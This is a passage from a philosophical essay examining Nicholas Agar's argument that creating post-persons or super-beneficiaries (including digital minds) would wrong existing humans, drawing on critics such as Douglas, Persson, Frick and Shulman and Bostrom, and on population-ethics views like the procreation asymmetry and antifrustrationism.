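However, both explanations fit these cases equally well, because carrots and monkeys have a lower status than the beings who benefit and also cannot reason about what to do. To tell the explanations apart, we would need a being that can reason but does not have the highest status, and no such being exists. Agar points out that the relational explanation leaves Kant's conclusions intact wherever no post-persons are involved. That makes it easier to accept, but it also means our judgments about present cases cannot support it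 over its rival.

Many people would kill one rabbit to save five others, and this example of Lloyd's may be evidence against the relational explanation. No rabbit in the case has a higher status than the victim, so the explanation suggests that the victim should be protected as a human would be. Agar could reply that the rabbit lacks protection because humans exist elsewhere. But then rabbits would gain a right not to be killed for the sake of other rabbits if humans died out, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that humans have the protection because of something about humans themselves.

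Agar also has to show that post-persons would often have a use for us. Douglas suggested to him that a small difference in status might matter only in emergencies. Agar replies that the differences we know of, between things and animals and between animals and persons, matter in many other situations too. He adds that researchers use monkeys because they are related to us, and that post-persons descended from humans might find us equally useful for studying their own diseases. They might also use human brains and bodies in ways we cannot think of, just as humans use many things that apes have no use for. Kurzweil predicts that enhanced minds will turn all matter into a medium for thought, and Agar notes that this could include the matter in us.

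Greater intelligence could also make such sacrifices unnecessary. According to Falao, Agar acknowledges in the book that posthumans might be clever enough to do their research without human subjects. And a computer would not need human tissue to study its own faults. Since intelligence helps people find both new uses for things and substitutes for them, we can infer little from it about how many humans post-persons would want to sacrifice.

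### Last in the queue

Agar thinks that humans would not get enough in return to make frequent sacrifices worth accepting, because lower status seems to protect a being from harm more effectively than it secures benefits. Monkeys suffer in research on Parkinson's disease, but we would not give a monkey the resulting treatment until every human patient had received it. We would also object if someone used new building techniques to house sheep in stimulating surroundings before using them to help humans in bad housing. Agar infers that post-persons would give us benefits only after meeting all their own needs. This is the closest the book comes to an argument about scarce resources.

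Douglas replies that Agar has forgotten his own assumption that post-persons never mistreat anyone. Monkeys are plausibly worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat monkeys. We should therefore ask how animals would fare if humans did to them only what morality permits. If morality required us to compensate them fully for any harm, they might be no worse off than if humans had never existed. Agar would then have no grounds for expecting post-persons who act justly to leave us worse off, and he never discusses how much compensation morality requires.

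This defeats any inference from how animals actually fare. It has less force against the examples of the Parkinson's treatment and the sheep, because there Agar appeals to what we think right, and most people would want a hospital to treat its human patients first even in a world without cruelty. But a monkey who comes last in the queue for a drug that would not exist without humans loses nothing by waiting. The experiment is what makes the monkey worse off, so Agar's argument requires the experiment to be permissible, as Crutchfield notes in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*. Readers who think it wrong to experiment on monkeys for human benefit can therefore reject the induction at its first step.

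Agar's examples support premise 3 best for things that humans already have and that only one party can use at a time. If post-persons have first claim on our grain, we lose food we would otherwise have eaten. A drug that post-persons invent is different, because humans did not already have it. The examples give much weaker support in the case of knowledge, since any number of people can use a discovery at once. Post-persons could not use up a cure for malaria by learning it first, although they could use up the capacity of the factories that made the pills. Douglas mentions Buchanan's prediction that enhanced people would speed up science and lower prices, which would also benefit the unenhanced.

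Compensation could also reach most humans but not the ones who suffer most. Suppose post-persons sacrifice one human in every hundred, who loses 40 years of life, and their medicine gives the other 99 one extra year each. The hundred would gain 0.59 years each on average, so before anyone knew who would die, all of them might prefer this arrangement out of self-interest. The one who dies still gets nothing, so her loss is uncompensated in Douglas's sense. But premise 3 is that existing humans in general would lose heavily, and here 99 out of a hundred would gain.

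In his longer paper on supra-personal moral status, Douglas adds that ordinary humans could become less immune to permissible harm without the overall distribution of immunity getting worse. Suppose ten people each have 100 units of protection, and one of them becomes a post-person with 200, while the others drop to 90. Total protection rises from 1,000 to 1,010. This increase may be relevant to whether the change is justified, but it does not compensate the nine who lost protection. If the post-person were instead a new being, all ten existing people would lose protection.

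The loss also depends on some people remaining unenhanced. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013), Agar again opposes radical enhancement, but Falao thinks Agar could still accept large changes if they came gradually over many generations. If everyone changed together, there would be no ordinary persons left for post-persons to sacrifice. Bronstein doubts that everyone would have the chance, because many of the world's poor cannot get even malaria treatment. Gradual enhancement also would not help existing humans if the new beings were machines built from scratch.

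### Would better beings spare us?

Sparrow thinks Agar is worrying about the wrong danger, because the most important question is whether post-persons would be likely to sacrifice us, not whether they would be justified in doing so. Humans abuse animals terribly, even though most people agree that animal suffering matters. We exploit apes that have as good a claim to be persons as many humans do, and we put human infants ahead of animals with a better claim to personhood. Sparrow even suspects that societies mark out those with higher status partly by mistreating those with lower status.

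Our treatment of animals supports Sparrow's fear better than Agar's conclusion, because it shows how superior beings use their power rather than what they are entitled to do. If the new beings treated us that way, our loss would be an injustice, but premise 3 requires a loss that we would suffer even if they behaved perfectly.

In practice, humans might not be able to tell a just sacrifice from an unjust one. Agar (2012) repeats in *Still afraid of needy post-persons*, his reply to critics, that we could not really understand why post-persons ranked above us. If they demanded a sacrifice, we would have to take its justice on trust. That trust is harder to defend if, as he suggests in his book, moral truths depend on a being's psychology. A ranking could then be true for post-persons without being true for us, and we could not assume that beings who followed it were treating us as we deserved.

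Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, hopes to avoid the danger by creating post-persons who would always act on their moral beliefs. He thinks humans' greatest moral weakness is that we often know what is right and fail to do it. His example is a tired man, "Mere Vojin", who takes the last seat on a bus ahead of a pregnant woman although he knows better. Even we hesitate to wipe out chimpanzees, and many of us who accept tests on rats condemn killing animals for fur or ivory. Morally better beings would presumably hesitate more to wipe us out, and they might also feel a special duty to the humans who chose to create them.

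This makes it less likely that they would exterminate us, but premise 3 requires Rakić to show more than that. He does not rule out that post-persons would sacrifice some of us in supreme emergencies or supreme opportunities. They could also refuse to wipe us out without leaving us most of the food. If they were entitled to the grain, they would have no moral reason to refuse it, even if they always did what was right.

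Rakić also argues that if morally enhanced post-persons did decide to destroy us, their decision would be morally superior to our wish to survive, because they make better moral judgments than we do. He concludes that we have a duty to create them. But a better judge can still be wrong in a particular case, so it does not follow that this decision would be superior. A duty to improve our own moral judgment is also different from a duty to create others with better judgment. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show that humans ought to accept the loss, not that they would be compensated for it.

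Crutchfield makes a more direct attack on premise 3. He points out that post-persons might not sacrifice us even if they were permitted to. He expects them to be at least as good as the best humans, and gives the example of Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector in Lvov who helped Jews hide from the Nazis in 1943. Socha, a former thief, at first took money for his help, but he came to see saving them as his mission and risked his life to bring them food and medicine. Crutchfield thinks that post-persons would likewise put our interests before their own, protect us from disasters and help us to flourish. If so, humans would gain from their existence.

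Crutchfield answers the objection that post-persons might care only about their equals by arguing that moral concern seems to widen as status rises. Humans, for example, look after many more kinds of animal than chimpanzees do. Even if he is right, his argument has a gap, because the others whose interests a post-person puts first include other post-persons. A researcher who tests a drug on monkeys need not be selfish, since she may be trying to save patients she has never met. An unselfish post-person might similarly give up its own grain for us, but it would still have to decide whether a third party's grain should go to us or to another post-person. If the other post-person had the stronger claim, unselfishness would not be a reason to choose us.

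Crutchfield also assumes that a being with higher moral status would be a better moral agent. But Agar's post-persons get their status from superior reasoning, and a super-beneficiary may be especially good only at turning grain into well-being. Crutchfield's argument gives us a reason to want generous beings, but it doesn't show that every being with a strong claim would waive it.

According to *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?*, humans have a reason to prevent the existence of enhanced people only if those people would harm them *impermissibly*, which is unlikely if they are morally enhanced. This objection would defeat the argument even if premise 3 were true. But Agar already answers it with his comparison to climate change, since people can accept a loss as just and still object to the choices that led to it.

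### How much abundance would help

The one hope Agar leaves humans is that technology will produce a "super-abundance" large enough to satisfy everyone at once. If post-persons' needs come first, humans get whatever is left, if anything, so growth in total resources helps humans only if those needs grow more slowly. Agar writes of post-persons' needs in one sentence and of their interests in the next, but a being's need for power and repairs may have a limit, while its interest in more knowledge or a longer life may not. Even beings with small needs could use up all the resources if their numbers kept growing.

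Giving post-persons absolute priority is harsher than any of the rules for dividing the grain between Anna and Bel. Under the rule that maximizes total welfare, Anna got 1/101 of the grain, and she would get the same fraction of any larger amount. She had 100 units before Bel existed, so she would be as well off as before if the total reached 10,100 units, and better off with any more. If she instead shared equally with 999 digital minds, the total would have to reach 100,000 units for her to get 100.

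Whether *existing* humans lose then depends on how fast output grows. At 3% a year, output takes about 156 years to grow 101-fold, so Anna would die before getting her 100 units back. If output doubled every year, she would have them back in less than seven years. Even if she shared with the 999, her rations would be reduced for only about ten years, provided that their numbers did not grow too. But the growth compensates her only if it would not have happened without the new beings. If ordinary machines could have produced the same abundance, she would have had 10,100 units to herself.

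More grain would not protect Anna from beings who wanted her body for research, although richer beings could more easily afford a substitute. It also would not give her a say in how society worked. Douglas notes that vastly enhanced beings might have a right to exclude us from politics, as we exclude children. Even if Anna had more food and better medicine than any human has today, she might then have no vote on whether she kept them.

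## Whether the value of new lives outweighs the human loss

Even if existing humans would lose heavily, the argument still depends on premise 4, that no reason for creating super-beneficiaries or post-persons is strong enough to justify the loss. The most obvious reason to create them is that they would have good lives, perhaps far better than ours. Agar's critics complain that he leaves this reason out.

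### Bad for humans and bad overall

In *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, the philosopher Ingmar Persson grants that post-persons are possible and supposes, for the sake of argument, that they would leave humans worse off. Creating them would then be bad *for humans*. But Agar concludes that it would be "a morally bad thing", which follows only if the benefits to post-persons are too small to outweigh the burdens on humans. Persson finds no argument in Agar's article that the benefits are too small, and concludes that Agar is biased towards mere persons.

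Agar does acknowledge that creating post-persons could have benefits, but he compares them to the jobs and profits from industries that emit greenhouse gases. He thinks the possible consequences of climate change outweigh those benefits, and he says the same is true of post-persons. The comparison does not show this, because the jobs and profits seem small next to a global disaster, whereas the lives of post-persons might contain far more well-being than humans would lose.

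In *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own*, a reply to Persson's criticism of *Humanity's End*, Agar (2013) argues that the unenhanced would be the worst off, and that benefits to the enhanced could not morally compensate for the "victimisation" of the unenhanced. Many people agree that the worst off should have some priority, but whether that priority outweighs the benefits to the enhanced depends on how much each group would gain or lose.

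Douglas makes an objection like Persson's using an imaginary case. In it, the world contains all its current sentient animals but no persons, and a God-like observer must decide whether to add some. Adding persons would make the animals' lives worse, partly because it would become permissible to sacrifice animals more often, and nothing would compensate them. But many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas thinks it is not at all clear that the observer would be wrong to create them. If the value of their lives can outweigh the animals' loss, the value of post-persons' lives might outweigh our loss.

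Anyone who rejects this conclusion but is glad that humans exist must explain why adding beings above us is worse than adding us was. But we are not neutral about whether we should exist, and we may be as biased as Persson thinks Agar is. A reader thinking of factory farms might well say that the observer should leave the animals in peace.

Hauskeller (2013), in *The moral status of post-persons*, also denies that creating post-persons would be wrong, even if their moral status were higher than ours. He thinks moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity. If he is right, calling their status "higher" is not a separate reason against creating them, and we have to look at what humans would lose.

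Douglas adds that the case for post-persons becomes stronger if they are existing people enhanced by technology. As long as they remained the same individuals, they would benefit from the change, if only because others could no longer sacrifice them so easily. Even someone who gives no weight to new lives has to count these benefits, since they go to people who already exist. A machine built from scratch is a harder case, because nobody existed beforehand to benefit from its creation.

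### How much the new lives would have to count

Suppose that ten billion humans each have a welfare of 80, on a scale where a life at zero is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. They could create 100 billion super-beneficiaries, each with a welfare of 500, but each human's welfare would then fall to 40. The humans would lose 10 billion × 40 = 400 billion units in total, and the new lives would contain 100 billion × 500 = 50,000 billion.

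On the total view, creating the super-beneficiaries is a vast improvement, since total welfare rises from 800 billion to 50,400 billion. On a strict person-affecting view, only the humans' welfare counts, so creating them is a loss of 400 billion. Shulman and Bostrom mention an intermediate view, which gives existing people extra weight but not absolute priority. The humans' loss would need 125 times the weight of the new beings' welfare for the two to balance (125 × 400 billion = 50,000 billion). Someone who thought that existing people mattered ten times as much as new ones would still have to favor creating the super-beneficiaries.

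The required weight would be lower if fewer super-beneficiaries caused the same loss. With a billion of them, their lives would contain only 500 billion units, and a weight of 1.25 would balance the two sides. But super-beneficiaries by definition get more welfare than humans do from each unit of resources. If they get *k* times as much, and welfare rises in proportion to resources, then moving resources from humans to them produces a gain *k* times as large as the loss, so premise 4 needs a weight of more than *k*. If premise 2 is based on how much the new beings would gain, then the more efficient they are, the stronger their claim is and the harder premise 4 is to defend.

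Giving priority to the worst off does not change this result much. If we express priority by adding up the square roots of everyone's welfare, the humans' loss is about 26 billion and the new lives add about 2,236 billion, still 85 times as much. Absolute priority would support Agar's conclusion, because the welfare of the worst off would fall from 80 to 40. But then the smallest loss to the worst off would outweigh any benefit to anyone else, and Douglas's observer could not create persons if those persons made the worst-off animals even slightly worse off.

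One problem with the total view is that it implies humans should also accept the fall from 80 to 40 for the sake of a trillion beings with a welfare of 0.5, since their welfare would total 500 billion units. This is a version of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh a loss to people who are very well off. But one can reject this conclusion and still think that lives with a welfare of 500 count for a great deal.

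### Making people happy and making happy people

Jan Narveson, who helped start the modern debate about population ethics, held that new happy lives do not count at all. Shulman and Bostrom quote his slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". If he was right, the 50,000 billion units give us no reason to create anyone. Premise 4 would then be easy to defend, because the new lives would have no value to offset even a small loss to humans.

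Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, defends an idea many people find appealing, known as the procreation asymmetry. It holds that we have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would foreseeably not be worth living, but no moral reason to create someone just because her life would be worth living. Frick cites the philosopher John Broome's remark that when we decide what safer roads are worth, we count the people whose lives they save but ignore those people's descendants, whose combined well-being is usually far greater. If new happy lives counted in full, ignoring the descendants would be an enormous mistake.

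According to Frick, anyone who accepts the asymmetry has to answer two questions. We have reason to save someone's life because more life is good for her, so why do we have no reason to give someone a whole life? And if a child's expected misery counts against creating her, why doesn't her expected happiness count in favor?

The first question remains open even if someone who never exists cannot be worse off for it. McMahan has pointed out that a life can be good for someone, because the good things in it more than make up for the bad, without being better for her than never existing. Persson later went further and argued that never existing *is* worse for merely possible people than having a good life. If so, we would leave 100 billion possible beings worse off by not creating the super-beneficiaries. But according to *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, his argument is invalid and has false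 premises.

Philosophers have often defended the asymmetry by limiting whose well-being counts. If only people who exist now count, we have no reason to create happy people, but we also have no reason to avoid creating miserable ones, which is hard to accept. If everyone who ever lives counts, whichever choice we make turns out to be right, so the view can't help us decide. If we never create the super-beneficiaries, nobody who ever lives has missed out on their happiness, and we were right not to create them. If we do create them, their happiness counts, and we would have been wrong not to create them.

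Ben Bradley has described a view that suits premise 4 better, though he does not endorse it. It scores each option by adding the positive welfare of people who will exist whatever we choose to the negative welfare of everyone, including new beings. In the example, not creating the super-beneficiaries scores 800 billion and creating them scores 400 billion. If one in every hundred of them had a miserable life at −100, creating them would score 300 billion.

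### People whose existence depends on the choice

Frick objects that views of this kind give the wrong answer when a choice determines who will exist. In his example, a woman has decided to have a child. Depending on when she conceives, she will have either a moderately happy child or a different, very happy one, and she could easily have the second. Almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to do so. But each child's existence depends on her choice, so on Bradley's view neither child's happiness counts and she has no such reason. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. The moderately happy child cannot complain that his mother made him worse off, since he would not otherwise have existed.

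Climate policy raises the same problem on a larger scale. It affects when people meet and have children, so after a few generations a high-emissions world would contain different people from a low-emissions one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that on a strict person-affecting view we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and may even have a moral reason not to if limiting it would burden people alive now. They expect most people to reject the strict view because of this. Agar could hardly accept that view, since he uses the harms of climate change as his model for the harms of creating post-persons.

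A strict view would also protect only humans whose existence doesn't depend on the decision to create super-beneficiaries. Suppose a government starts a program today that will produce super-beneficiaries in 150 years. The humans who then live at 40 instead of 80 would not have existed without the program, and their lives will still be worth living, so the program will not have made them worse off. Shulman and Bostrom accept that there would then presumably be no duty to avoid creating super-beneficiaries, though there would be no duty to create them either. On this view, the case against creating them is strongest when they will arrive soon, while people who would have existed anyway are still alive to suffer the loss.

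### Reasons that depend on someone's existing

Frick thinks these views fail because, like the total view, they treat well-being as something we should promote, and disagree only about whose well-being to promote. *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (Frick 2020) argues instead that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and compares having children with making promises.

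Someone who has promised to water a neighbor's plants has a reason to water them. People have a reason not to make promises they would break, but no reason to make promises just because they would keep them. Similarly, we have a reason to ensure that *if* someone exists, her life goes well. We can do this by creating a happy person or by creating nobody, and we fail only if we create someone whose life goes badly.

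If this is right, the super-beneficiaries' happiness gives us no reason to create them. But Frick also wants to explain why the woman should have the happier child, and this part of his view could support creating super-beneficiaries. Suppose a generation of humans will have successors in any case, and could use the same resources to produce either ten billion human children with a welfare of 80 or ten billion super-beneficiaries with a welfare of 500. If someone who is going to create a child should choose the one who will have the better life, it seems these humans should choose super-beneficiaries. Frick could resist this conclusion, since he holds that the asymmetry is compatible with a moral concern for humanity's long-term survival. But that concern would be a separate reason to have human children, and he would have to weigh it against the difference in welfare.

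Other philosophers dispute Frick's explanation. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find it more plausible than earlier attempts, but argue that it relies on a further asymmetry that Frick does not explain. Aaron (2022) argues that the comparison with promising fails, and that the asymmetry does not follow from the idea that we should benefit people for their own sake. The forum post *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick makes three conceptual errors, including using the term "state-regarding reasons" in two senses. These critics can still accept the asymmetry. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, offers his own explanation of why the asymmetry and the common judgment about the woman's choice are both true.

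The intuition may well survive these disputes, but people form it by thinking about ordinary children. Using it to defend premise 4 means saying that 100 billion lives far better than any of ours count for nothing. Frick mentions weaker versions. On one, happy new lives count for something but much less than benefits to existing people, which is the weighted view again. On another, new lives are neutral only within a certain range of welfare, and we have a reason to create a life above that range. Suppose the range ends at 100 and we count only the welfare above that level. The super-beneficiaries' lives would still contribute 40,000 billion units, a hundred times the humans' loss. Someone could therefore be indifferent to whether another happy child is born and still think we should create super-beneficiaries.

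One could also avoid putting a number on new lives by treating populations of different sizes as incomparable, as Hong does with populations that contain different groups. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) raises a problem for this idea. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether two possible people, Dora and Eli, come to exist. In the first gamble, Dora gets a fairly good life on heads and Eli gets one on tails. In the second, both get such a life on heads and neither does on tails. Each person has an even chance of the same life in both gambles. If we now make the lives in the first gamble slightly better, that gamble is better for each of them, and so presumably better overall. But the first gamble always produces one person, while the second produces two or none, so on this view no result of the first is better than any result of the second. It is hard to see how the first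 gamble could then be better overall.

Even if this could be answered, incomparability would not support premise 4. If a world with super-beneficiaries is incomparable with a world without them, it is not worse, however much humans lose.

### Good lives that offset bad ones

In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) asks how to combine the asymmetry with a plausible treatment of uncertainty. This matters because nobody can guarantee that a new life will be good. If the possible misery of new beings always counted and their possible happiness never did, even a tiny risk of misery would count against creating anyone, including the next generation of humans.

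Shulman and Bostrom cite Thomas for a kind of view on which good lives can offset bad ones. On such a view, we have no duty to fill the future with happy beings, but we must make sure its total well-being is above zero. Suppose that, whatever we do, the future will contain miserable beings whose welfare adds up to −1,000 billion. Humans at 80 each add 800 billion, which leaves a total of −200 billion. If creating super-beneficiaries still reduces human welfare by 400 billion, the total falls to −600 billion, and it takes 1.2 billion super-beneficiaries at 500 each to bring it back to zero. We would have a strong reason to create slightly more than 1.2 billion, but no reason to create 100 billion.

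On this view, premise 4 could be true in a good future and false in a terrible one. But offsetting does nothing for the miserable beings, who suffer just as much when others are happy. Preventing their misery would be better, if that were possible. Shulman and Bostrom note that asymmetric views can also be demanding here, since they imply that we ought to accept large losses for existing humans to avoid creating digital minds with extremely bad lives.

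### When creating them is good but not required

Agar argues that we should not create post-persons because humans would lose out and we have no obligation to create them. This assumes that only an obligation could justify the loss to humans. Most people think that a couple with no duty to conceive a fifth child may still have one if their other children will get less attention and a smaller inheritance, but not if the others will starve. The couple has no obligation in either case, so to tell the cases apart we have to compare the reasons for and against having the child. Likewise, if creating post-persons would be good but not obligatory, Agar still needs to show that the good is too small to justify the loss to humans.

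In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer clarifies this gap by distinguishing reasons that can *require* us to act from reasons that can only *permit* an act that would otherwise be wrong. Pummer thinks the suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, while the happiness in it gives us only a permitting reason to create it. On this view, nobody has to have happy children, but the children's happiness can make it permissible to have them despite the suffering their lives will also contain.

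If permitting reasons can also justify losses to third parties, the super-beneficiaries' happiness could make it permissible to create them, though never obligatory. Premise 4 would then be false even if the asymmetry holds. But it is not clear that permitting reasons can justify such losses. When a child's happiness makes up for her own suffering, both belong to the same person, whereas the humans in the example would bear a loss so that others could be happy. Many people think this needs a much stronger justification.

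### A reason that only humans have

Agar's defenders could drop the claim that creating such beings would be bad overall and argue instead that there is a human-relative reason not to do it. Persson's charge would then not apply. This version also fits Douglas's case well. The observer is not an animal and has no special tie to animals, so it may be permissible for the observer to create persons. The animals would have a reason to refuse if they could choose, and humans would be in the same position as the animals.

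A strict person-affecting view is less flexible, because it gives everyone the same reason to protect those who already exist. On this view, the observer would have to leave the animals alone, and creating humans would have been a mistake. Existing digital minds could also object to the creation of better ones on the same grounds.

A reason that only humans have is enough to show that we humans have some moral reason not to create super-beneficiaries, but it does much less to support premise 4. The defenses of partiality towards humans considered earlier allow us to favor our own kind slightly, but not to give a human's loss 125 times its usual weight.

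People might instead say that morality does not require anyone to give up half of their welfare for a greater good. This seems right, but it permits humans to refuse without requiring them to. If all ten billion humans freely chose to live at a welfare level of 40 so that the super-beneficiaries could exist, their permission to refuse would be no reason to stop them.

The case would be different if a few people created super-beneficiaries without asking anyone else. The rest could complain that nobody else was entitled to give up their welfare. Many people think it wrong to impose a grave loss on someone without her consent, even for a much larger benefit to others, and this supports premise 4 better than loyalty to our species does. People need not appeal to being human to make this complaint, or treat the new lives as worthless. But we do not usually ask everyone's consent before creating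 beings who will have claims on them, as when parents have a child who will need a school and a doctor. The complaint therefore has to rest on the size of the loss, and people who accept such limits on harming others disagree about whether a large enough benefit can override them.

### Deciding without knowing which view is right

Few of us can be certain which of these views about new lives is correct. Shulman and Bostrom draw on work by Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord about how to act when we are uncertain about population ethics. One method is to multiply an act's value on each theory by our confidence in that theory, then add the results.

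Suppose someone is 98% confident in the strict person-affecting view and 2% confident in the total view. Creating the 100 billion super-beneficiaries has a value of −400 billion on the first view and 49,600 billion on the second. Its expected value is 0.98 × (−400) + 0.02 × 49,600 = 600 billion, so she should create them even though she is nearly sure that this would be wrong. The expected value is zero when her confidence in the total view is 0.8%, or 1 in 125. This is the same figure as before, because a small chance that new lives count in full has the same effect on the calculation as giving each new life a small weight.

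This method usually favors the theory with the most at stake, however improbable that theory is. It also assumes that a unit of welfare matters equally on both theories, but a common scale is as hard to justify for two moral theories as for two people's preferences. If we rescaled the theories so that each had the same amount at stake, the person who was 98% confident in the strict view should not create the super-beneficiaries.

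Shulman and Bostrom accept that some ways of handling uncertainty imply that we should give all our resources to super-beneficiaries, even if we thought this was probably not their best use. They find it more plausible that we should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if we thought super-beneficiaries should probably have everything. Someone who leans towards the strict view could use the same reasoning to justify creating a small number of super-beneficiaries. If a billion of them reduced human welfare by a hundredth as much as 100 billion would, each human's welfare would fall from 80 to 79.6, and the new lives would contain 500 billion units of welfare.

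## Whether we may avoid duties by not creating those who would hold us to them

Someone who cannot decide how much new lives are worth might still see a simpler reason not to create super-beneficiaries or post-persons. Their needs would override ours, but if we never create them, those needs will never exist. Agar relies on this reasoning in his case against post-persons.

The principle has a weaker and a stronger version. On the weaker version, we *may* decline to create a being because we do not want the duties we would have to it. On the stronger version, those duties are a moral reason against creating it. The argument against creating such beings needs the stronger version, because being permitted to decline does not give us a reason to do so.

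### Promises and hungry children

Suppose a man asks his sister to promise to pay his rent for the next ten years. If she promises, she will owe him the money even if she comes to regret it. But she may refuse, even if her only reason is that she would rather spend the money on travel. This supports the weaker version of the principle, but not yet the stronger one, since she would do nothing wrong by promising if she had the money to spare.

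Now suppose she has saved the money for her daughter's operation. She has a strong moral reason not to promise it to her brother, because her daughter already has a claim to it. Her brother would also have a claim once she had made the promise, but that would not justify making it. This case does support the stronger version, because someone else would bear the loss.

People also think that a couple should not have a child they cannot feed, usually because the child would go hungry. A super-beneficiary would not go hungry, because its claim to the grain comes before ours. A closer comparison is a couple who could have a fifth child only by letting their other children starve, since their reason not to have the child is what would happen to the others.

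The principle allows us to prevent needs, but it does not excuse us from needs that already exist. One might object that arranging one's life to have fewer duties is evasive, like crossing the street to avoid someone lying injured on the pavement. A man who does that behaves badly because the injured person still needs help, whereas not creating a super-beneficiary leaves nobody without grain.

### Needs that never arise

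Christoph Fehige defends a more general view that would support the principle. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues that a satisfied preference and no preference at all are equally good, other things being equal. He calls this *antifrustrationism*. On this view, we have a duty to satisfy the preferences of people who exist, but we do no good by creating more people with satisfied preferences.

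Suppose someone gives Anna a drug that makes her want a fig, and then gives her a fig. If we set aside any pleasure she gets from eating it, it is hard to see how she is better off than if she had never wanted one. Fehige holds that, in the same way, creating a being and satisfying all its preferences is no better than not creating it. If a satisfied preference is no better than none, and a frustrated preference is worse than a satisfied one, then a frustrated preference is also worse than none. New beings' preferences can therefore make the world worse if they go unsatisfied, but cannot make it better even if we satisfy them all.

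This would make premise 4 very easy to defend. Suppose a super-beneficiary used Anna's grain to satisfy a thousand of its own strong preferences, while ten of hers were frustrated. The satisfied preferences would add no value, and the frustrated ones would make the world worse. This would still be true if it satisfied a million preferences and only one of hers was frustrated.

But the same reasoning applies to human children, because everyone has some preferences that go unsatisfied. On this view, a person who lived happily for a thousand years but was bored for one afternoon would have a life slightly worse than no life at all. Parents' wish for a child still counts, so having one can still be permissible under antifrustrationism. But the view implies that the child's life, considered by itself, always counts against having the child, which few people would accept. Hedonists have another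 reason to reject the view, because they think the pleasure of eating the fig is good even if Anna would not have missed it.

Antifrustrationism does not always favor humans either. Suppose the next generation will contain ten billion beings whatever we do, and each will have 50 frustrated preferences if they are humans but only five if they are super-beneficiaries. If the preferences are equally strong, antifrustrationism implies that we should create the super-beneficiaries. It counts against adding a super-beneficiary to the people who already exist, but can support creating one *instead of* a human child.

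### Children whose care costs more

In a reply to Agar, David Wasserman questions whether it would be wrong to create post-persons because of their costly needs, even if they had a higher moral status than we do. He is right to question this, because some people already have children knowing that they are likely to need expensive medical care. Once born, such a child has a strong claim to that care, and other people pay for much of it. If costly needs alone were a reason not to create someone, they would count against having such a child.

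Some people have accepted this conclusion. Catholic Culture's *The Faustian Cost of Prenatal Testing*, an essay critical of such tests, describes a column by the British journalist Claire Rayner about the Lawsons, who had refused prenatal tests before their daughter Domenica was born. Rayner objected that society would have to share the burden of their decision and that the couple would not be "paying the full price of their choice". Becker's *What is a disabled life worth* describes a speaker in Framingham, in the United States, who feared that taxpayers would face large bills if parents did not choose abortion after a prenatal diagnosis. Both Democrats and Republicans condemned his remarks.

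The burden on others is separate from the good of the child. McMahan, in *Preventing the Existence of People with Disabilities*, points out that if a disabled child's life would be worth living, existing cannot be bad for the child. He also denies that causing someone to exist with a disability violates that person's rights. If it did, it would also be wrong to save an infant's life when the only way to do so would cause the same disability, a conclusion he finds implausible.

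McMahan's first point applies equally to super-beneficiaries and post-persons. Having needs that others will meet is not a misfortune, although Agar's phrase "morally needy" makes a post-person sound unfortunate. If the new being's life would be good, the reason not to create it has to be what others would lose.

Supporting a disabled child usually takes very little from each other person. If the child's care costs $5 million over a lifetime in a country of 50 million people, each person pays ten cents. If there were 10,000 such children, each person would pay $1,000 over a lifetime, which matters but would not leave anyone hungry. Anna, by contrast, lost 99 of her 100 units of grain to Bel under the rule that maximizes total welfare.

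Many disabled people also find the argument from cost insulting, since it suggests that their communities would be better off without people like them. This reason to reject the argument does not yet apply to super-beneficiaries, because none exist to be insulted, but it would apply once we had created the first one. A society that refused to create more because of the cost would then have to explain to an existing member why its kind was unwelcome.

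### Newcomers by birth and at the border

The birth of any child, disabled or not, gives other people new duties. In *Immigration Restrictions and the Right to Avoid Unwanted Obligations*, Hidalgo uses this fact against the philosopher Michael Blake, who claims that it is wrong to impose obligations on others without their consent. Blake applies this claim to foreigners who enter a country without permission, because its residents then have to protect the foreigners' rights.

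Hidalgo imagines a woman, Rebecca, whose decision to have a child benefits some people and makes no one worse off. Her fellow citizens now have to protect the child's physical security and provide other benefits. They did not consent to these duties, so if people have a right against unwanted obligations, Rebecca has violated it. Hardly anyone thinks she has, which is good evidence that there is no such right.

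Someone might reply that a state can refuse entry to migrants more easily than it can stop births, which would require it to interfere with its citizens' bodies and families. This is a good reason not to forbid Rebecca to have a child. But Blake's principle implies that she would do wrong by having one, and the reply does not explain why she wouldn't.

Hidalgo's example also shows that acquiring a duty is different from suffering a loss. Rebecca's fellow citizens have a new duty, but they may gain more from her child's work and taxes than they spend on the child. The same may be true of a family with eight children. We should therefore understand the principle as counting losses, so that new duties matter only when fulfilling them leaves people worse off. The principle then depends on premise 3.

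Migrants also differ from children because they exist whether or not a country admits them. If guards turn a refugee back at the border, they keep her from making claims on that country's residents, but she still needs food and safety. A principle about preventing needs by not creating needy people therefore doesn't support excluding her. A country might have other reasons for limiting immigration, but it would have to weigh them against needs that already exist.

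### Which differences matter

Agar could try to distinguish super-beneficiaries and post-persons from disabled children and large families by arguing that the new beings would require more resources in total, that they would leave others below a decent minimum, or that their needs would outrank everyone else's.

A large total loss to others is not enough to show that we shouldn't create a being. If a being took one dollar from each of ten billion people, the total would be $10 billion, but nobody would have a serious complaint. The loss is also hard to judge one being at a time. Suppose there are a million humans, each with 100 units of grain, and every new digital mind is entitled to an equal share. The first mind reduces each human's share by only 0.0001 units, and whoever creates it can truthfully say that nobody will notice. But once there are three million minds, each human has only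 25 units. Whether the loss is a reason not to create such minds therefore depends on the size of the whole program and on whether others are likely to start similar ones.

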